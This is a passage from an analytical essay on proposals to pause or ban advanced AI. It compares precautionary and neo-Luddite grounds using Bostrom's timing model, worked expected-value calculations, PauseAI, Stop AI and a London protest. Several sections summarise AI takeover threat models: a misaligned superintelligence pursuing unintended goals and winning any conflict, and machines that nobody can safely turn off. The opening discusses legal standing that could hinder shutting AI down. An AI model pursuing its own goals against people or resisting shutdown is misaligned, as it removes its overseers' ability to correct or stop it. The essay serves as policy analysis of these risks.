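The precautionary principle can also support protecting AI systems. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) applies it to the possibility that advanced AI systems are conscious or have interests, and that people might therefore be wronging them by treating them as objects. It proposes limited legal personhood for systems that pursue goals on their own, model themselves and respond to norms. This requires about the lowest possible standard of knowledge, since safeguards are warranted because nobody can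 rule out that such systems matter morally. Legal standing might make it harder for governments to shut AI systems down, so these safeguards could conflict with precautions against the dangers of AI.

### Would a pause lower the risk?

A pause makes AI safer only if researchers use the time well and nobody else builds the dangerous system meanwhile. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to spread concern about AI, doubts that an early pause would achieve much. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI, because they can then test that system and use it to help with the research. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, several years of moderate progress, and slow progress after that. These phases are assumptions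 unsupported by measurements, but if they are roughly right, a year's pause just after such a system exists would reduce the risk much more than a year's pause now.

Stopping at the last moment is also difficult, because somebody has to contain the finished system while studying it, and its owner has to resist using it with competitors close behind. Bostrom acknowledges that the leading company is a few months ahead at most, which leaves it little time to pause alone. A supporter of an early pause can reply that governments need years to negotiate a treaty and install inspectors, so they can't wait until the dangerous system exists to start.

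Another objection is that rivals could keep developing AI during a pause. PauseAI replies that it wants an international treaty that would bind China too, and that the Chinese government has its own reasons to fear AI it cannot control. The group notes that China did not allow chatbots until September 2023 and was the only country to mention a possible pause at a UN Security Council meeting on AI safety. This shows that China might negotiate, but a government that restricts what its citizens can ask a chatbot may still want powerful AI for itself.

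*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" to make a treaty enforceable. The system would stop dangerous training runs by restricting access to computing power. Joep Meindertsma, PauseAI's founder, is a co-author. A working button would answer much of the objection about rivals, but only if the countries that make and own the chips agreed to install it.

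A badly designed pause could be worse than none. *We're Not Ready*, an essay on pausing from the Effective Altruism Forum, describes rules with so many loopholes that compliance depends on good faith. People who worry about the risks would then leave AI development, while those who don't would race ahead. Bostrom adds that governments might exempt military projects, that signatories might cheat in secret, and that the system needed to catch them could push the world towards totalitarianism. A pause could also become an unintended permanent ban, a risk he considers greatest under a strict global treaty because the work could not continue anywhere.

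A further objection is that hardware would keep improving during a pause. The AI researcher Nora Belrose, quoted in PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures*, points out that the computing power a given sum buys doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate it would grow fourfold during a five-year pause and sixteenfold during a ten-year one. Once the pause ended, companies could use all of it at once, and AI might advance too suddenly for anyone to adapt. PauseAI thinks this unlikely, but would guard against it by also pausing the relevant improvements in computing. That would make the pause safer but much more expensive, because chips have many uses besides AI.

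### What would delay cost?

Bostrom's main argument is that waiting could do harm, because about 170,000 people die every day and a superintelligence might cure disease and ageing. He thinks building one is more like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient than like Russian roulette, to which campaigners often compare it.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

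(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on ending ageing, but less than one might think. If people gained only 20 years, for a total of 60, the same calculation would still favour launching at any risk below 33%.

Bostrom then considers waiting while safety research lowers the risk. Waiting is worthwhile when the initial risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate speed. If research is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little while people go on dying. The best delay is usually a few years at most. Bostrom opposes a long pause now and sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": develop AGI quickly, then be ready to pause briefly before deploying it fully.

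The best delay also differs from person to person. Someone old or gravely ill gains more from an early launch than a healthy 20-year-old, who has more time to wait for better odds. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would make the best launch date earlier. A breakthrough against ageing that did not need superintelligence would make it later. He writes that waiting 50 years might make sense if people became confident that age-related decline would soon fall by 90%.

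All of this counts only the interests of people who are already alive, a standard that philosophers call person-affecting. It leaves out the later generations that extinction would prevent from existing. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned a second analysis, aimed at minimising existential risk, but set it aside because of length. He also appears to have written a comment under another copy of the paper, saying that he would not claim the person-affecting standard is the correct one. The paper therefore answers campaigners who say that a pause is in everyone's own interest, but not those who care most about humanity's long-term survival.

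The surgery comparison is also weak because a patient chooses an operation and bears the risk, while a company that launched superintelligence would choose for eight billion people, most of whom it had not consulted. Haggstrom writes in *Full speed ahead* that he is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he has more to gain from haste than most people. He still finds the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances and fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

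### A worked example

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5% if developers go ahead now and 3% if they go ahead after a five-year pause. Count the future as worth 1 if it goes well and 0 after a catastrophe, and let *d* be the share of its value that each year of delay destroys. Going ahead now is worth 0.95 on average. The pause is worth more only if

0.97 × (1 − *d*)⁵ > 0.95.

Solving for *d* gives about 0.0042, so the pause raises expected value as long as each year of delay reduces the future's value by less than about 0.42%, or roughly 2.1% over the five years.

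Whether the loss from delay is below the limit of 0.42% a year depends mostly on whose future counts. The 170,000 daily deaths amount to about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the world's population. If superintelligence would have saved all of those people, and only people now alive matter, the loss exceeds the limit and developers should go ahead. To be justified on these assumptions, a pause would have to cut the risk from 5% to about 1.3%.

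Bostrom's own model is even less favourable to waiting, because it converts a remaining life expectancy of 40 years into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. With the risks in this example, his formula gives an average of 1,330 more years of life if the launch happens now and about 1,200 if it happens after the pause.

The conclusion reverses if future generations count equally. Five years is a negligible part of a future that might last a million years. The main risk of waiting is then that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, ends humanity first. The chance of that would have to exceed 0.42% a year, or about one in three per century, to outweigh the benefit of the pause.

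However, the benefit is an assumption. Binder modelled a similar trade-off in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) and was surprised at how easily risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. In his model, waiting stops being worthwhile once another year reduces the risk from AI by less than it adds in risk from other sources. If research during the pause made no progress, waiting would not be worthwhile even at the start.

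The pause might also cause a catastrophe of its own, for instance if one nuclear power attacked another's data centres to enforce it. Even a small chance of this makes a large difference:

| Chance that the pause itself causes a catastrophe | Highest yearly cost of delay at which the pause still pays |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.42% |
| 1% | 0.22% |
| 2% | 0.01% |
| 2.1% or more | The pause never pays |

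Rival countries can have the same effect. Suppose the risk falls to 3% if every country keeps to the pause, but rises to 8% if a careless country breaks it and builds superintelligence first. If the chance of a breach is above 40%, the pause makes catastrophe more likely overall, even if the delay itself does no harm.

#### What maximin recommends

Campaigners who appeal to the worst case often assume that going ahead could kill everyone, while a pause could at worst waste five years. Under maximin, which ranks options only by their worst outcomes, the pause is then the better choice, however small the risk of extinction and however much is lost by waiting. If the pause could also end in catastrophe, maximin no longer gives a reason to prefer it.

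In the worked example, a 3% risk of extinction remains after the pause, so extinction is the worst outcome of both options. The pause is better only in that people would live five more years first. The fall in risk from 5% to 3% was the reason for pausing, but it makes no difference under maximin. A permanent ban would be better than either option under this rule, provided that it worked and caused no catastrophe itself. Maximin is therefore a better argument for Stop AI's demand than for PauseAI's.

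Gardiner's restrictions on maximin would exclude the example anyway, since the example supplies probabilities and many people care a great deal about what they might gain from superintelligence. In real life the probabilities are missing, as the range of safety researchers' estimates, from 2% to 97%, shows. The condition about gains is harder for supporters of a pause to meet, because they would have to argue that a longer and healthier life matters little compared with keeping what people already have.

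Minimax regret, a rule for comparing options by how much people could lose by choosing wrongly, supports the pause more strongly. In the next table, a good future is worth 100 and the five-year delay subtracts 2.

| | AI is safe now | AI is unsafe now but safe after the pause | AI is unsafe either way | Worst outcome | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98 |
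| Pause | 98 | 98 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Developers lose 98 if they go ahead when a pause would have saved everyone, and 2 if they pause needlessly, so the rule clearly recommends pausing. If we add a case in which AI was safe all along and a war over the pause destroys civilisation, the greatest regret from pausing becomes 100, and the rule narrowly recommends going ahead. Like maximin, the rule does not depend on how likely such a war is. Anyone defending a pause on precautionary grounds therefore has to say which dangers of the pause are credible enough to count, and apply the same standard to the dangers of AI.

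### When disaster seems nearly certain

Yudkowsky and Soares need none of these rules. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligence would kill everyone if any group built it with methods like today's. As quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*, the claim covers any builder "anywhere on the planet" using "anything remotely like current techniques". Their reasoning has roughly four steps:

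- Engineers do not write an AI system's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody knows how to choose or check what it ends up wanting.
- A superintelligence made this way would almost certainly want something its makers did not intend.
- It would pursue those goals with resources that people need to live, and it would win any conflict.
- Its makers could not learn from their mistake, because the first failure would kill them.

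Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is conditional on somebody building superintelligence. According to a review in Lawfare, they spend little time predicting when AGI will arrive. But they are confident about what would follow, and they think the evidence is already good enough for governments to act on. This makes their argument one for prevention rather than for precaution, which would mean acting in spite of uncertainty.

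When the risk of catastrophe is very high, the losses from delay hardly matter. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 95% now and a five-year pause would lower it to 90%. The pause would double humanity's chance of survival, from 5% to 10%, and would be worthwhile even if each year of delay destroyed 12% of the future's remaining value. In the extreme case where the risk is very high and safety research achieves almost nothing, the best choice in Bostrom's model is never to launch.

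They propose a correspondingly severe remedy, which Bostrom describes as a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it, and research into better algorithms. Their proposed treaty has no end date, but he reads them as wanting humanity to build superintelligence eventually, perhaps after genetically enhanced scientists work out how to do it safely. If he is right, they want a very long pause, though the condition for ending it is vague.

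Calling this argument preventive does not make its conclusion probable. Lawfare's reviewer asks whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity and what would happen before anyone built the first superhuman system, and both questions remain open. The conclusion can also be much less likely than any single step. If each of the argument's four steps had a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be about 66%.

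Someone who accepts only the lower figure, or one lower still, can support the same halt for precautionary reasons. *The statement IABIED is true even if the book IABIED is*, a LessWrong post that abbreviates the book's title, argues that a non-negligible chance of doom, rather than a 99% chance, is enough to justify shutting down AI development when the stakes are astronomical. Those conditions are not sufficient, since the worked example shows that a 5% risk may or may not justify a pause, depending on the pause's downsides and what it achieves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says that a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to motivate worldwide enforcement. If a critic persuaded Yudkowsky and Soares that the true risk was 10%, they would lose their argument for prevention but could still ask for the treaty as a precaution.

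## Tests that tell a precautionary position from a neo-Luddite one

People can ask for the same halt for quite different reasons. One supporter of a ban on superintelligence may fear an accident, another may expect to lose their job, and a third may think people should live without such machines however well they work. Five questions, drawn from the definitions of Luddism, neo-Luddism and precaution, help to separate them:

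1. Scope: does the objection cover one kind of system, or modern technology at large?
2. Ground: is the complaint about a possible accident, about lost livelihoods and control, or about what technology does to human life even when it works?
3. Lifting condition: what would have to be true for the halted work to resume?
4. Burden of proof: who has to prove what, and how much proof is enough?
5. Attitude to success: if the technology worked as its makers promise, would the objection disappear?

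The scope of a movement's demands shows whether it is anti-industrial. Anti-Tech Resistance, for example, cannot accept any halt that leaves power stations running. But scope doesn't distinguish precaution from the Luddism of 1811, because the framework knitters also objected only to particular knitting frames and worked on others.

The three positions differ most in their grounds for objection. A precautionary argument concerns a harm that may happen. The Luddites complained mainly of harm that had begun or that they could see coming. Anti-industrial writers complain of effects, such as dependence and lost freedom, that they think modern technology always has. Most campaign groups give several grounds at once, which makes them hard to classify by this test.

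A condition for lifting restrictions matters because precaution responds to missing knowledge, so better knowledge should be able to end it. The European Commission requires regulators to review precautionary measures for this reason. Workers in a labour dispute also have a condition, but it concerns terms such as pay or a say in decisions, while anti-industrial neo-Luddites have none. Lacking a condition does not prove that someone is an anti-industrial neo-Luddite, because they may believe that the danger is permanent.

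The burden of proof is the weakest of the five tests. Jerry Mander and the Wingspread participants both put it on the people promoting a technology, so this test can't separate neo-Luddites from supporters of strong precaution. How much proof a group wants still matters, because it determines whether anyone could ever meet the group's condition for lifting restrictions.

The last test is to suppose that the feared accident could not happen and see what remains of the objection. This can reveal reasons that people have not stated, but it is also the easiest test to answer insincerely, because nobody has to act on a hypothetical.

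### Two thought experiments

One test is to ask who would still object if a company built a superintelligent system and proved to every competent critic that its operators could always control it.

One protester in *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) expects superintelligence to kill everyone but is otherwise "pretty bullish on AI progress" and thinks it will be good for humanity overall. Without the danger from superintelligence, this protester would have no reason left to protest. That position is about as purely precautionary or preventive as any.

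If a company proved that it could control a superintelligent system, PauseAI would be only partly satisfied, because it also wants democratic control. Stop AI would lose its main argument, that no experiment could show such a system to be safe forever. But it also believes that "human thought should always remain at the forefront of intelligence", and the proof would not change that belief. The signatories of the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence would split. Stuart Russell described the statement as a demand for adequate safety measures, which the company would have met. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, whom Hardin quotes, called superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral", and his moral objection would remain even if the danger were removed.

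Proof that an AI system is reliable and controllable would not address many other opponents' objections. A screenwriter is no better off if the system that replaces them is reliable, and a controllable system may use just as much water and electricity. Anti-Tech Resistance might object more strongly, since people are likely to depend most on machines that work well.

Now suppose the system is equally safe, but a single firm owns it. The system does every job more cheaply than a person can, and wages disappear.

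A labour neo-Luddite would oppose a firm's AI system that was safe but put people out of work. Brian Merchant told NPR's *Get with the times* that real Luddites oppose "technology being used to exploit people". A protester who feared only extinction would take the job losses seriously but would need a new argument for a pause, and might prefer to tax the firm. None of the three steps in Dario Amodei's September plan deals with who owns a safe system or how people would live without wages, though he could well object to the system on other grounds.

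PauseAI would also object, for more than one reason. Matilda da Rui, its head of strategy, told Shaastra in *Pause before you leap* (2026) that AI is becoming an extremely centralised form of power. She worries that people who lose their jobs will also lose their political influence, even if the state pays everyone a basic income. This worry is close to that of the labour neo-Luddites, although PauseAI's main demand is precautionary.

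A further change to the story separates people who want a share of the gains from people who want something else. If the firm gave everyone an equal stake and a comfortable income, the complaint about wages would disappear, but da Rui's worry about influence would remain, as would the worry of someone who values the work itself. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* quotes an illustrator at a London protest who said that a time might come when "we won't have to make work", and who was not looking forward to it. Anti-Tech Resistance would reject the arrangement entirely.

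These answers are all inferred from what people have said, and some people would surely answer differently if the offer were real. The framework knitters are a rare case where employers came close to testing this, and the attacks largely stopped once piece rates went back up in 1811.

### Eight positions compared

| Position | Scope | Ground | Lifting condition | Burden of proof | If the technology worked as promised |
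|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter, 2023 | Training of systems beyond GPT-4 | Mainly loss of control; also jobs and propaganda | Six months | On developers, by implication | Most of the case disappears |
| PauseAI | The most powerful general AI systems | Catastrophe; also undemocratic power | Safe methods and democratic control | On developers, who must show "provably safe" AI | Accepts it under democratic control |
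| Stop AI | Smarter-than-human AI; in its written proposal, nearly all neural networks | Extinction, job loss, loss of purpose, fake content | None | On developers, but it thinks proof impossible | Still objects |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Superintelligence | Varies by signatory | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | On those who want to build it | Depends on the public |
| Amodei's plan, 2026 | The pace of frontier AI | Loss of control and misuse | Does not apply, since training continues | Companies open their safety practices to outside evaluators | Welcomes it |
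| Writers Guild strike, 2023 | AI in film and television writing | Livelihood and credit | An acceptable contract | Not at issue | Objects unless writers agree to the terms |
| New York's data-centre bill, 2026 | New data centres of 20 megawatts or more | Energy, water, household bills, local consent | One year | Developers must disclose the effects | Largely unaffected |
| Anti-Tech Resistance | Industrial technology as a whole | Harm to nature and freedom | None | Not at issue, since it considers the harm established | Still objects |

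The Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, is the clearest labour case. Its members struck from May to September 2023 over pay, staffing and AI. Under the contract that ended the strike, a writer may use AI if the company consents, but the company cannot require it. Companies must also tell writers when they give them AI-generated material. The contract did nothing to slow AI research, and the union didn't ask for that. Like the framework knitters, the writers fought over who would use a machine and on what terms.

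New York's data-centre moratorium is harder to classify. According to the National Law Review's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor’s Approval*, the bill would stop the state's environmental regulator from issuing permits for new large data centres for one year. It exempts projects already under construction and requires a study of the industry's effects on power, water, land and pollution. In *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers*, Casper (2026) quotes state senator Kristen Gonzalez, who wanted communities to have a voice and corporations to pay their fair share of the costs.

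In July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order instead of signing the bill straight away. The order imposed a moratorium of up to a year on projects above 50 megawatts, with more exemptions than the bill. According to Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *Push still on for more extensive data center legislation* (2026), the legislature's bill also contains permanent rules, including standards for construction wages and a requirement for 90% renewable energy by 2040, so legislators evidently expect data centres to be operating then.

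Halting permits while officials study the effects is a precautionary measure, but much of the complaint is about who pays for new power lines, which is an ordinary dispute over costs. The timing also weakens the precautionary reading, because the moratorium lasts 12 months and the study is due within 18, so permits could resume before the study is finished. The fixed six-month pause in the 2023 letter had the same weakness.

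Similar proposals have appeared in at least a dozen other states, and Maine's governor vetoed one in April. Someone who fears superintelligence might support all of them to slow AI down, while their neighbour might support them in the hope of a lower electricity bill.

Stop AI's demands go much further than its slogan. In an undated proposal, the group asks governments to destroy every general-purpose model at or above the level of GPT-4. It then recommends limiting the training of any neural network to 10¹² arithmetic operations, one ten-trillionth of the 10²⁵ it suggests as a starting limit. An ordinary graphics chip performs 10¹² operations in about a second, so the limit would cover nearly every neural network in use. Stop AI would phase these out slowly to keep infrastructure working, but says that collapse would be better than extinction.

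The same proposal would let each profession vote to bar AI tools to protect its jobs, and would ban AI-generated text, images, audio and video outright. It therefore combines a precautionary argument about extinction, a labour demand and a broad rejection of one technology. But Stop AI does not object to power stations or cars, so it is not anti-industrial in the way Anti-Tech Resistance is. It says it would ban only as much AI as humanity's survival requires. On social media in January 2026, it described its aim more narrowly, as a permanent global ban on superintelligence.

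### Bill Joy and the Unabomber

*Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), by Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems, is the essay that most obviously mixes the categories. Joy quotes a long passage about intelligent machines that he had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He learned only on turning the page that Ted Kaczynski had written it. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured a friend of Joy's, and Joy considered the bombings criminally insane. He also called Kaczynski "clearly a Luddite", but did not think this was reason enough to dismiss the argument.

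The passage describes three futures. In the first, people let machines make more and more decisions, because they make better ones, until nobody can safely turn the machines off. In the second, a small elite controls the machines, no longer needs anyone else's labour, and may get rid of the rest of humanity. In the third, the elite is kind and everyone is healthy and well fed, but people have no serious purpose and are no freer than domestic animals. The first two futures resemble the fears behind the two thought experiments. Only someone with an anti-industrial objection, or something near it, would be so troubled by the third.

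Joy's own argument is mostly about catastrophe. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a self-replicating machine or an engineered germ could spread from a single mistake. Small groups might also be able to make them with knowledge alone, without the rare materials nuclear weapons need. He cited the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk of human extinction is at least 30%, and suggested that even the possibility of extinction should make people proceed "with great caution".

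He proposed relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He modeled this on the American decision to give up biological weapons, a commitment other countries then joined through the 1972 convention. He wanted inspections, an ethical code for scientists, and whistleblowers.

Joy's position is much narrower in scope than Kaczynski's. He wrote that the Industrial Revolution had "immeasurably improved everyone's life", and he thought that rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing if scientists developed it carefully, so he did not want to abandon even genetic engineering as a whole. He objected mainly because of the risk of accident and misuse. But he gave no condition for resuming the work, and his answer to the last test is mixed. He doubted that people who merged with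 robots would still be human, and he questioned endless economic growth. Those doubts would survive a proof of safety, and Mander could have accepted them. Paul Berg, who led the call for the 1974 moratorium, could have accepted Joy's argument about accident and misuse.

Critics focused on Joy's quotation from Kaczynski, the Unabomber. Woudhuysen's *Tidings of Joy (NOT)* calls the essay a "doom-mongering attack on IT" that makes a friendly reference to the Unabomber. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) was fairer, and said that sensationalists had seized on one extract from an essay about the risks of future technology. Joy agreed with part of Kaczynski's prediction but rejected his remedy, since the inspections Joy proposed would need working governments, laboratories and computer networks.

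Kurzweil (2000) raised a more substantial objection in *Promise and Peril*, arguing that these developments were inevitable and that people should rely on ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. If Kurzweil was right, relinquishment would fail, which would make Joy a bad strategist but not a Luddite.

### When a lifting condition amounts to a ban

Joy's example of biological weapons shows why a permanent ban need not be neo-Luddite. The 1972 convention sets no date for countries to start making such weapons again, and its signatories went on doing biology. They thought the danger would last and the benefits were small. Someone could say the same about superintelligence and still want every other kind of technology.

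The reverse case is a condition that nobody can meet. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, raised this objection to the 2025 statement. The Marketing AI Institute summarises his question as how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without first building it. Ball said he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply said "we shouldn't do this ever". The phrase "until proven safe" worried him because he could not see how existing research could go on under such a rule.

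Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, was surprised because he had assumed the drafters meant the condition as a concession to people like Ball. The blogger thezvi, who collected the exchange in *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe. He thinks people should reduce the risk to a level they can accept, as they do with most technologies.

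Ball's objection is weaker against the wording of the statement, which asks for "broad scientific consensus", not proof. Scientists can reach consensus without proof, as they did at Asilomar. The objection applies more strongly to PauseAI's phrase "provably safe" and to MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would halt development until it "can proceed without these risks". Read literally, the treaty would make the halt permanent, because the risks it lists include misuse by malicious actors, and hardly any powerful technology has ever been free of that.

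Whether a condition can be met depends on facts about AI that nobody yet knows. Other evidence can help show whether a group means it: whether the group has said what proof would be enough and who would judge it, and whether it wants anyone to look for that proof. Stop AI openly fails this test. It proposes a new federal agency that would employ only people who believe that controlling a superintelligence is impossible, so the people able to reopen the question would not want to. PauseAI accepts that the problem may have no solution but doesn't require regulators to think so. It would be more convincing if it named a judge and a standard of proof.

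For a company that wants to train a larger model, a condition it cannot meet has the same effect as a ban. The difference matters more to a government deciding whether to fund safety research, because the results could persuade only PauseAI.

One bill in Congress contains both kinds of halt. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator is running, with clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Congress could meet that condition by itself. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes the ban on superintelligence as permanent. That ban is broader than the bill's title suggests, because it also covers systems that only match human abilities across a wide range of tasks, which most people would call AGI.

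### Public consent

The second condition of the 2025 statement, "strong public buy-in", does not fit a purely precautionary argument. The public could refuse even a safe superintelligence because of jobs, religion or a dislike of the companies, and any such objection could keep the ban in place. The condition also makes the statement easy to misdescribe. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) opens by calling it a ban until the technology "can be deployed safely", which leaves out public buy-in.

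Precaution can include public participation. The Wingspread participants also wanted it, and people who bear a risk have a claim to a say in whether to take it. But that argument applies only to risk. If the public may still say no once the risk is gone, the clause rests on a different principle, that a few companies should not remake everyone's life without permission. A labour neo-Luddite would agree with that principle, and so would many people who have never thought about Luddism.

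The signatories' remarks confirm the mixture. The actor Stephen Fry said there was "simply no need" for superintelligence, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari also called it unnecessary. Harari still wants controllable AI tools, and Fry spoke of getting the most from what AI offers, so neither was rejecting AI. But if superintelligence is unnecessary, a safe version is unnecessary too, so their arguments would partly hold in the first thought experiment.

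The clause also doesn't reliably protect anyone. The statement doesn't define "strong" or specify who would measure it, and a company might win consent through advertising. Kokotajlo recalls hearing at OpenAI that the company needed "to sell the public on AGI" or people would not let it be built. The firm in the second thought experiment, rich enough to own the only superintelligence, could probably afford an effective campaign.

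### The London march

On 28 February 2026 about 300 people walked past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. PauseAI organised the march with Pull the Plug, a group set up a few months earlier by Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion.

The organisers wanted different things. In its invitation, PauseAI asked the heads of AI companies to support a pause "in principle", meaning that they would stop if everyone else did too and independent auditors checked. Pull the Plug wanted the government to fund citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear from experts, and to carry out the assemblies' decisions on AI. MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) summarises a joint appeal to the government that contained both demands.

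Pull the Plug's name sounds more hostile to technology than its programme is. The group says on its website, "We're not pulling the plug on AI", and calls AI helpful for spell checks. Its target is a handful of billionaires making decisions for everyone else. Its complaints include lost jobs, copied art, discrimination, and chatbots that give teenagers mental health advice, though it also mentions AI going rogue. An assembly with binding powers might severely restrict AI or welcome it, and Pull the Plug would have to accept either result. By these tests it is close to labour neo-Luddism, with the public in place of workers.

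The marchers were at least as varied. Transformer's reporter met a musician who wanted a licence for each legitimate use of AI, and several people worried about data centres and water. Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, said, "I'm not a luddite, but I wouldn't like to promote the extinction of humanity." Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) described the message as close to the climate group's own demands for truth, safeguards and citizens' assemblies.

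Nobody knows how many people came for each reason. PauseAI UK reported equal numbers from the two main groups. A commenter on *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* estimated from sign-ups that Pull the Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's by three to one. At the protester's table in the discussion afterwards, three people worried mainly about extinction and three about other things. Neither the sign-ups nor a table of six is conclusive, but both suggest that a large part of the crowd would have kept objecting even if AI had been proven safe.

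Some marchers were uneasy about the people they marched with. The protester who feared only extinction disliked that the event felt "generic lefty anti-big-tech", and would probably not come to another that PauseAI ran jointly with a group they disliked. On the other side, sayyesdono, in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, had a low opinion of PauseAI and thought it futile to ask technology companies to behave morally, but noticed that the crowd was more mixed than its figureheads.

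The tests work best on arguments. The march itself cannot usefully be classified as precautionary or neo-Luddite, because a crowd does not have a ground or a lifting condition. "Stop, because nobody can show that this is safe" is a precautionary argument whoever makes it, and "stop, because it will take our work and give the money to its owners" is a labour argument even when da Rui makes it on PauseAI's behalf.

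Organisations can also be classified, though less cleanly, by their published demands, since a government could grant these and members who disagree with them can leave. Individuals are the hardest to classify because many hold several arguments at once, and few have had to say which they would give up last. Marching beside neo-Luddites does not make someone a neo-Luddite, and people who march with PauseAI would not necessarily all stop protesting if the alignment problem were solved.

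### Does the distinction flatter one side?

A union organiser might object that the tests are rigged. They treat willingness to change one's mind in response to evidence as the mark of precaution, which makes researchers worried about extinction look reasonable and workers worried about wages look stubborn. The last test also assumes that a technology that works as promised should be accepted, which neo-Luddites dispute.

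The first complaint is a fair warning about how people might use the tests, but the tests don't rank anyone. The labour position often has stronger evidence, because an illustrator can point to work she has lost, while nobody can point to a superintelligence that has escaped. Labour demands are also easier to satisfy. The Writers Guild got its contract in under five months, while PauseAI, though open to evidence, may be waiting for a proof that doesn't exist.

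The second complaint rests on a misreading of the last test. "I would still object" is a respectable answer, and it was Mander's answer on nuclear power. A company or government can conclude from it only that more safety research will not persuade the person who gave it.

The objection is partly right, because some answers do sound better in public than others. Campaigners against AI have the same incentive as Martin Teitel, the opponent of biotechnology, to talk about safety when they mean something else, or to offer a condition they expect nobody to meet. A group's slogans are therefore weaker evidence than how it responds when offered part of what it asked for.

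## How "Luddite" is used as an insult and as a chosen name

People applied the word "Luddite" to critics of AI years before anyone campaigned for a pause. In January 2016 ITIF, the American think tank that later attacked precaution in AI policy, gave its 2015 Luddite Award to "a loose coalition of scientists and luminaries" who had warned that AI could doom humanity. Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking were the best known. The public chose among ten nominees in a month-long poll, and the "alarmists" won with 27% of the vote.

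ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, denied in the same announcement that Musk and Hawking were Luddites themselves. He called them pioneers of science and technology, and said it was hard to think of anyone who invested as much as Musk in advancing AI. But he complained that they had "given aid and comfort to an increasingly pervasive neo-Luddite impulse". He thought they were frightening politicians and the public, who might then support less research.

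Atkinson based the award on the effect of what people said, regardless of how they felt about technology. Raw Story's *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'* (2015) gives ITIF's definition of a Luddite as "someone who seeks to hold back the introduction of new technologies". In its list of nominees, ITIF (2015) added that neo-Luddites had swapped sledgehammers for bad ideas and wanted a world "largely free of risk, innovation, or uncontrolled change".

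That definition leaves out why someone wants to hold a technology back, and for how long. The other nominees included states that limited automatic licence-plate readers, governments that favoured taxi drivers over car-sharing services, and a paper industry that opposed electronic labels. The taxi drivers probably have most in common with the Luddites of 1811, who were also defending a trade. Dario Amodei would also qualify, because he wants AI companies to slow down, although his own company builds frontier models.

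ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, a critique from February 2016, notes that the previous year's main winner was the state governments that stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to customers. ITIF had therefore sided with Musk's company one year and given Musk a share of the award the next. The two awards are consistent if "Luddite" only means someone who holds back a particular technology. But most readers take the word to mean someone who dislikes technology in general, and Atkinson's denial did little to stop them. The Independent's *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* quotes the denial, but its full headline says they won "Luddite of the Year".

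A critic in ACM Ubiquity asked whether the people behind the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which removed ozone-destroying chemicals from commercial use, were Luddites too. Both treaties hold back a technology, so ITIF would have to either call these people Luddites or narrow its definition. The critic agreed with ITIF that some alarms are bogus, including those about vaccines, but thought the honest response was to point out the errors.

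### Newer names for the same people

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) used the word as an insult in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, writing that markets and technology had been making people richer for centuries "despite continuous howling from Communists and Luddites". He also named the precautionary principle as an enemy and claimed that it would have prevented nearly all progress since people first used fire. That might be true of Jerry Mander's rule that every technology is guilty until proven innocent, but it is not true of the European Commission's version, which requires regulators to weigh costs and review their decisions.

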